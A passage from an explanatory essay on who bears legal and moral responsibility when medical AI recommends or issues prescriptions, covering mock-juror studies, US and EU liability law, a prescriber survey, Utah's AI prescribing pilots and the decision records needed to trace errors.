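In a study published in March 2026, the same group tested whether the way the radiologist worked affected how jurors judged him. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When he had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care. When he had read it both before and after the warning, 53% did. The patient's injury and the AI's finding were the same in both versions, so participants were responding to the care he had taken.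 According to AJMC (2026), an American journal on managed care, the study cannot predict real verdicts and did not test cases where the AI misses the problem.

This could matter for prescribing software that makes its recommendation only after the doctor has entered an order. If she keeps her original drug, the record shows that she made her own choice and then had a chance to reconsider. No one has tested whether jurors would give her the same credit as the radiologist who read the scan twice.

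These results also give doctors, including prescribers, a reason to defer to software. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," said Grayson Baird, one of the researchers. He was thinking of radiologists who order unnecessary follow-up tests to protect themselves.

### What courts have decided so far

Very few judges have ruled on injuries involving medical AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, not all of them in healthcare. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a badly designed menu could affect a later case about a machine-learning model.

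In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a case about drug-management software, the patient's side claimed that a badly designed screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled an order when they had not, and the court let the claim stand. This kind of defect is fairly easy to show because a witness can point to the screen and describe the misunderstanding, and the patient doesn't have to explain how an algorithm chose a drug.

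*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is the case closest to unexplained advice, though it concerns screening. A program for checking heart health classified a young adult as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The doctors followed its output, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against the doctors to go to trial, on the argument that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The developer's licence gave the doctors the final decision, and the developer did not count as a healthcare provider under state law.

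The developer in *Sampson* benefited from a contract the patient had never signed. Other courts have allowed negligence claims against software developers, and Mello and Guha expect outcomes to keep varying by contract and by state.

In a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about misuse of AI. These are still only allegations, and no court has yet ruled on what the law requires. Sokol advises that doctors should be able to justify following or rejecting a recommendation without relying on the fact that the software made it.

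### The hospital's liability

A patient can often sue the hospital as well as the doctor. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, a rule called vicarious liability. If a nurse employed by the hospital carelessly gives a dose that the software displayed, the hospital has to pay along with her or in her place. The rule doesn't apply to independent contractors, as many American hospital doctors are. The hospital may still be liable for them if it presented the doctor as one of its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

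A hospital can also be negligent itself. American hospitals have a duty to check that the doctors they admit to their staff are competent, both at admission and periodically afterwards. A patient could argue that a hospital owes similar care when it chooses software that recommends drugs, though some courts may find the comparison far-fetched because a program isn't a member of staff. A hospital also has to maintain the equipment and software it uses. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, which Mello and Guha describe, the plaintiff claimed that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.

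It is unclear how much a hospital must investigate a product before buying it. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico court suggested that a hospital might be negligent for failing to look into a product's safety, but did not decide how far that duty went. The court doubted the value of making hospitals repeat the FDA's work with far less data. That objection is weaker for software, because its performance can differ from one hospital to the next.

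The hospital's settings can matter as much as its choice of product. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of training slides, Mello describes an invented case about warnings rather than treatment. A hospital uses a program called VitalSign, which checks 60 items in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse if the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Nurses previously screened every patient at the start of each shift by observation and with a simpler calculator. Suppose the hospital stops that screening, and a patient whose predicted risk stays at 20% develops sepsis unnoticed. A claim against the hospital would be stronger than one against the nurse, who followed its instructions, because the hospital chose to stop the screening and rely on an alert set at 25%.

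### The maker's liability

Product liability would often suit an injured patient better than negligence, because she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the maker was careless. The defect can be in the design, in how a particular item was made, or in the warnings. If a dosing model has had little testing in people over 80 and its instructions do not mention this, the family of an 82-year-old harmed by its advice might claim that the warning was inadequate.

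American courts have been reluctant to apply these rules to software, partly because it is not a physical object and partly because they have seen decision support as a service to the doctor who decides. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha cite, the court dismissed design claims on the ground that algorithms were not products. This may be changing. In May 2025, in another non-medical case, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design.

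Makers can also argue that a trained clinician stood between the product and the patient. Under the learned intermediary rule, which American courts developed mainly for prescription drugs and devices, a maker usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to tell the patient what matters. The rule makes sense for a drug whose label lists its interactions, since the doctor can compare the list with what the patient takes, but less sense for software that gives a dose without reasons, because the doctor may not have the information to catch an error. A maker that told regulators its users could review the basis of each recommendation would also be harder to defend if evidence at trial showed that they could not.

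Federal law protects some makers too. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review, called premarket approval. In 1996, it had refused the same protection to the maker of a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an existing device. Nearly all AI devices have reached the market through clearance, so their makers rarely have this protection. Software that is not regulated as a device has no FDA approval for its maker to rely on.

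### Contracts between hospitals and makers

The hospital and the maker can agree in advance who will pay. Suppose a hospital pays a family $2 million because a dosing model's output was wrong. If the licence caps the maker's liability at $200,000, the hospital bears at least $1.8 million. If the maker has instead promised in the licence to cover the hospital's losses from errors in the model's output, which is called an indemnity, the maker pays the whole sum.

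Mello and Guha think hospitals can get good licence terms, because many AI developers are competing for contracts and patient data. They suggest that developers should pay for errors in the output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. The licence should also set a minimum level of insurance, since an indemnity is worth little if the company giving it has no money. It could also usefully require the developer to explain how it validated the model and how the hospital should audit it.

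Dividing errors in this way works only if someone can tell the two kinds apart. Suppose a model recommends too high a dose for a patient with failing kidneys. The maker blames the hospital for entering an old blood result, and the hospital blames the maker for a model that did not check the date. Without a record of what the model received and how it used the result, the dispute could be expensive to settle. A good contract would specify who keeps that record.

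Some makers voluntarily accept liability for injuries their software causes. Digital Diagnostics does so for its system that detects diabetic eye disease, and carries malpractice insurance for it. A maker of treatment software would find this harder, because its insurer would have to estimate how many patients had been harmed by advice whose correctness is difficult to check.

### New European rules on defective products

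The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, whether the hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. Member states must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, but a substantial update can bring an older program under the new rules.

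The patient must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the software broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

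Another presumption addresses systems that are too complex to explain. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the point despite any disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. She must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the difficulty of explaining an AI system's inner workings as a reason to help the patient. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

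Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis-dosing tool in 2027, and a man dies after a doctor gives the vasopressor dose it recommended. His family's expert finds that the tool recommended unusually high doses for several patients with the same heart condition, who did badly, but she cannot say what in the model caused this. Without that explanation, the claim would probably fail in most American states. Under the directive, a court could find that the family faces excessive difficulty in proving its case and that a defect is likely, and the maker would then have to show that the tool was safe. If the family had only an unexplained dose and a death, they would not have shown that a defect was likely, because patients with sepsis often die even when treated well.

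The doctor's involvement gives the maker little protection under the directive. If a defect and a doctor's mistake together caused the death, the maker is still liable to the family for the full amount, though it may be able to recover part of it from the hospital. A contract cannot limit what the family can claim from the maker. The maker could still argue that it instructed doctors to check the dose and that the tool was safe when used that way. It could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has kept or introduced an exception to that defence.

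The directive covers makers, so a claim that a doctor or hospital was careless still depends on national law. But a hospital that builds a dosing tool for its own use may count as the maker, and would then be liable for defects without proof of carelessness.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped patients who sue for negligence. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A patient harmed by unexplained advice will therefore often find it easier to sue the software's maker than the hospital that chose it.

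### How missing reasons affect the evidence

When software gives no reasons, patients have more trouble proving a claim against its maker. Mello and Guha found that patients have to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one. Most American states also require them to identify a reasonable and safer alternative design. If the software used a readable dosing formula, a patient could find the line that ignored kidney function and propose a corrected one. If it used a neural network, her expert might need access to the model and its training data, as well as weeks of testing, which few patients can afford.

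How the lack of reasons affects a claim against the doctor depends on the dose. Suppose the doctor gave twice the usual dose of an anticoagulant because the software recommended it, and the patient bled. If the screen had shown that the software was using a weight of 100 kg for a 50 kg patient, the patient could easily prove that the doctor should have noticed. Without that information, it is harder to prove that the doctor should have known the recommendation was wrong. But the doctor also has no medical reason for doubling the dose, and an expert witness is unlikely to accept "the software recommended it" as one. If the doctor gave the usual dose, she can defend it as normal practice without the software's reasons.

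A doctor who ignored the advice may benefit if the software gave no reasons for it. She can tell the court that she had no reasons to weigh against what she knew about the patient, and a note made at the time would support her. If the screen had warned that the patient's potassium was high and she gave a drug that raised it further, the warning would be evidence against her. A hospital that adds reasons to the screen therefore adds to what its doctors are expected to have read. If the screen shows a dozen lines of explanation, most of them irrelevant, a doctor could be liable for missing the one that mattered.

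Opacity mostly helps the maker in the United States, because the patient has the burden of proof and loses if neither side can explain the dose. In Europe, it can help trigger a presumption of defect, which a maker that cannot explain its own system may struggle to rebut. To do so, the maker would want good validation results for patients like the one who died, and a way to rerun the software with that patient's data.

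Patients and doctors both need the software's logs as evidence. Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply to medical devices in 2028, hospitals will have to keep these logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could destroy the only evidence of which dose the software recommended, and leave the doctor without her best way to show that she followed the advice correctly.

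## Who should bear responsibility when the clinician cannot see the reasons?

A court can order a hospital to pay for a nurse's mistake even if no manager could have prevented it. Moral blame is harder to transfer. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually held that someone is to blame for a harm only if she knew or could have known what she was doing, and had control over it. A doctor who gives penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy meets both conditions.

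A doctor who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Suppose software recommends 10 mg of a drug for a patient who should have 5 mg, because it used someone else's kidney result. The doctor sees only the dose. She could refuse it, but if the software is usually right, she cannot tell this case from the many in which refusing would be a mistake. She signs the prescription, which carries only her name.

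The clinician may still deserve some blame, because people are responsible for ignorance they could easily have avoided. If the kidney result was one click away and the drug is known to be dangerous in kidney failure, she should have looked. If the error was hidden in a pattern across forty variables, she could not reasonably have found it.

"Responsible" has more than one meaning. The doctor may owe the patient an honest account of what happened without deserving blame for it, and the software's maker may owe the patient compensation even if no one there was careless.

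### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that doctors could absorb liability for software recommendations that they neither understand well nor control. The comparison is to a heat sink, which draws heat away from an electronic component. The doctor's job shrinks to a quick check of the output, but she is still responsible for the whole decision.

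In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a related pattern, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although automation had helped create the conditions for them.

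A liability sink differs from a moral crumple zone because it concerns who pays rather than who gets the blame. For example, a doctor may lose her reputation even if her insurer pays the whole claim.

Both ideas are warnings about what may happen to doctors, and few cases have tested them so far. The *Sampson* lawsuit fits, since the court let the claim against the doctors proceed and dismissed the negligence claim against the developer. The warnings apply best to errors that look ordinary. They are weaker for extreme doses, because doctors in the simulated intensive care ward stopped most of those.

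### Four ways to assign responsibility

Regulators tend to keep responsibility with the clinician. Utah lets companies test AI under relaxed state rules, and according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every clinical agreement names licensed professionals "who carry responsibility for what the tool does". The patient then has an identifiable person to ask, who can usually examine her and can always reject the software's advice. A doctor who expected blame to fall on the software would also have less reason to check its recommendations.

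The main objection to holding doctors responsible for the software's errors is that it does not give them any means of finding those errors. Defenders can argue that doctors already rely on laboratory results they cannot verify. But if a laboratory reports the wrong potassium level and the doctor treats the reported level correctly, people normally blame the laboratory.

Another option is to hold responsible those who control the software's design and deployment. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) defend this view for software that prescribes by itself. The maker chooses the training data, the goal and the patients for testing. The hospital chooses the wards, the settings and how many staff check the output. Either can fix an error for every future patient, whereas a doctor can only catch it one prescription at a time.

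However, no one at the company that makes the software has met the patient. If a man tells his doctor that his stools are black, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and she still gives him a full dose of anticoagulant, the maker's control over the design does not excuse her. Makers could also escape responsibility by sending every doubtful case to a doctor for approval. She would then have to approve more cases, still without being given reasons for the advice.

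Responsibility could instead depend on what each party could have known. LaRocco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in the software's recommendations. Uncertainty is aleatoric if the case itself is ambiguous, for instance because trials do not favour either of two drugs, and epistemic if the software has data on too few similar patients. They suggest that responsibility for a bad outcome rests more naturally with the clinician in an ambiguous case, where she made the final choice, and with the developer if the software lacked the data to make a reliable recommendation.

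Blaming people only for ignorance they could have avoided is the fairest of the positions about blame, but it could reward developers for not testing their software. A developer that never tested its model on people over 80 could truthfully say it didn't know the model recommended doses that were too high for them. Each party therefore has to be judged by what it should have found out, and someone must decide what that is for every kind of software. Even then, a patient may be injured when every party has behaved reasonably and no one is to blame.

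That patient would do best if compensation did not depend on fault. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, expect that courts would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. They want law reformers to consider risk pooling, in which everyone who makes or uses the software pays into a common fund. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries from public funds without making patients prove fault.

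The cost could be modest for low-risk drugs. Suppose software renews a million prescriptions a year, ten patients suffer serious injuries, and the fund pays each of them $200,000 on average. The levy would be

(10 × $200,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = $2 per renewal

A fund of this kind pays for harm without giving anyone a reason to prevent it, unless makers with worse records pay more into it. The patient also doesn't learn what went wrong, and she would still have to show that the treatment injured her.

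Compensation and blame can be decided separately, though. A fund could pay the patient first and then recover the money from a maker or hospital whose carelessness caused the injury. The doctor would still owe the patient an explanation, and would answer for the checks she could reasonably have made. This seems better than any of the four positions alone, but it needs good records of each decision.

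### What prescribers think

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers about AI agents that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. The study is a preprint with a convenience sample recruited through email lists, and most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system. Of all respondents, 86% used AI at work.

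At most 5% of respondents would let an agent issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, even for low-risk drugs and patients without complex conditions. Support was equally low for letting it renew prescriptions for high-risk drugs, but reached 23.5% for low-risk renewals in simple cases and 14% in complex ones.

The researchers then described a safeguard in which the agent would stop and send the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) chose the answer that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without this safeguard. Some of them may oppose all such prescribing, since no other answer fit that view better, so the figure does not measure how many would permit agents that had the safeguard.

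Respondents also rated the safety of two agents compared with one that never sent cases to a clinician, on a scale where 3 meant "about the same". An agent whose stated confidence matched how often it was right scored 3.71. An agent with unreliable confidence scored 2.06, so respondents on average considered it less safe than the agent that never sent cases to a clinician. Clinicians may fear that unreliable confidence would create false reassurance. Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to have the main say over the confidence level that triggers a review, and no other party had majority support.

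The researchers described both kinds of uncertainty without using the technical terms, and asked what the screen should show when the agent hands over a case.

| Preferred display | Several drugs are defensible | Few similar patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Other answers | 13.7% | 16.2% |

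Many prescribers seem to want software to withhold its suggestion when it has little data on patients like the one being treated. That is reasonable, but it is only a preference. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw several options tended to pick one of them whether the options were good or bad.

### Whom the prescribers held responsible

The questions on responsibility described a case in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. In two of the four versions, the agent neither reported its confidence nor asked for review. In the other two, it did both, and a clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. Within each pair, the agent's confidence was low in one version and high in the other. Respondents rated how responsible the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient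 were on a scale from 0 to 5.

On average, respondents rated organisations higher than individuals in all four versions. But LaRocco and colleagues averaged the clinician's rating with the patient's, which was the lowest in every version. Suppose someone rated the clinician 4, the patient 0 and each organisation 3. The individuals would average 2 and the organisations 3, although this person held the clinician more responsible than anyone else. The comparison therefore can't show that prescribers held organisations more responsible than clinicians.

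The gap was smallest when the agent had low confidence and the clinician approved the prescription. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility if they can make a real judgement under acknowledged uncertainty. Respondents did rate the clinician 0.16 points less responsible when the agent had been confident. That difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. Another plausible explanation is that people excuse a doctor for trusting a confident system.

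In the versions with review, the clinician both learned the agent's confidence and approved the prescription, so any extra responsibility could come from the approval alone. The survey also didn't vary whether the agent gave its reasons, so it is only indirect evidence on unexplained advice.

Respondents gave patients the least responsibility, even though the patients had consented to the agent's use. In the respondents' view, then, a consent form did not shift responsibility to the patient.

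Liability was also the main worry in the 67 written comments. Some respondents refused to use AI if they would have to answer for its mistakes, and others wanted payment for taking on the risk. One wrote that "black boxes with no visible rationale should not be prescribing meds". Clinicians have an interest in where responsibility falls, so these answers are better evidence of what they would accept than of what is fair.

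### When no one reviews the prescription

The extreme case is software that prescribes without a clinician reviewing each prescription, because the clinician then cannot use what she knows. There is little evidence about this. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, in which software prescribed a drug to prevent a complication of bone marrow transplants. Even in that trial, physicians could veto the prescription.

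Utah is moving towards this case in stages. The company Doctronic has an agreement with the state to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Its AI asks the patient about side effects and changes in health, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. State officials waived the rules that would have prevented this, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

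In the pilot's first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. For every 100 requests, the number of renewals a physician would have held back is

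72 × 0.09 ≈ 6.5

Without review, those six or seven patients would have received their drugs. Most would not necessarily have been harmed, and some doctors might have renewed the same prescriptions. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

The state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension in April 2026, but the AI office kept it going. The office has since removed two drugs from the list, and a group of drugs can now leave the first phase only after 250 renewals in that group and the office's approval. A doctor still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The agreement's first term was due to end that month, and extending it required a new decision by the office.

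Since 5 October 2026, a newer pilot has gone further by letting Nolla Health's app start treatment for mild to moderate acne, using only creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that two physicians check each prescription in the first phase. To move to the next phase, the app must match the physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who should not have the drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the first phase covers 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians will review prescriptions only after the app has sent them. After that, they will check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

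At that last stage, if three of a month's prescriptions are wrong, the chance that a 10% sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Every prescription will carry a clinician's name, but she may never have seen the prescription or had any control over it. It is fair to hold her responsible for the rules she approved, for example if they failed to exclude pregnant patients. If the app made an error despite sound rules, her name shows whom to contact but is a poor reason to blame her.

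Utah's documents place responsibility on both AI companies and licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and patients keep all their usual legal remedies. Companies in the pilots must insure against harm from the AI or carry the risk themselves. The office also insists that licensed professionals remain responsible. This helps patients by giving them two parties to pursue, but it doesn't settle how those parties should divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about what the company would owe for errors. The state's slides list later changes to the terms to clarify liability.

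At the federal level, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. LaRocco and colleagues describe authorisation by a state or the FDA as enough, but the bill requires both. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced it in January 2025. It is not yet law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Calling software a practitioner would not make it morally responsible. Software cannot apologise to a patient or fear losing its licence, so people would still have to answer for what it prescribes.

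### Records that let people trace responsibility

LaRocco and colleagues distinguish documents that describe a system's average performance at release from a record of each decision it makes. Only the record can help after an injury. They accept that regulators of self-driving cars rely on event recorders more than on explanations. A decision record can work like an event recorder without making the model readable, as long as an investigator can see what went in, what came out and what people did next.

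| Record | What it can reveal | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data the software received, with dates and sources | A wrong, old or missing value | Whoever supplied the data; the maker, if the software should have rejected it |
| Software version and local settings | An update or a changed threshold | Maker or hospital |
| Advice, confidence and any request for review | An error in the model or its safeguards | Maker |
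| What the screen displayed | Whether the clinician could have seen a warning | Maker, hospital or clinician |
| Clinician's response, its time and any reason given | Whether she accepted, changed or refused the advice | Clinician |
| Number of cases she had to review | Whether she had time to check | Hospital |

Suppose a man with failing kidneys receives a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys and hearing, and he loses some of his hearing. If his record showed a two-month-old kidney result because the hospital's laboratory link had failed, the hospital bears the most responsibility. If the result was correct and the software began recommending full doses after last week's update, the software's maker may be at fault. If the software advised a reduced dose and the doctor raised it, she needs a good reason for doing so.

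The last two rows of the table should be read together, because a log that shows only that the doctor accepted the dose in four seconds will make her look careless. If the hospital had given her ninety recommendations to review that hour, she had an average of forty seconds for each. She used only a tenth of that, but even forty seconds would have been too short to examine a patient's record properly. If the log leaves out the number of cases, she could become a moral crumple zone, blamed for the effects of a workload the hospital set.

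Hospitals need especially complete records of advice from language models. The same question can produce a different answer the next day, and a company may withdraw the version that gave the original advice. An investigator may then be unable to reproduce the answer, so the hospital has to save the full prompt and the exact answer when the advice appears.

Utah's pilots produce some of the records needed to assign responsibility. Companies file monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI, and outside auditors review decision logs. Nolla's prescriptions carry a label showing that AI initiated them, so a pharmacist can tell that the named clinician may not have written them. The auditors' logs omit patients' identities, which protects privacy and still lets the auditors find repeated errors. But an injured patient needs the record of her own prescription, and someone other than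 the company she may sue should hold a copy.
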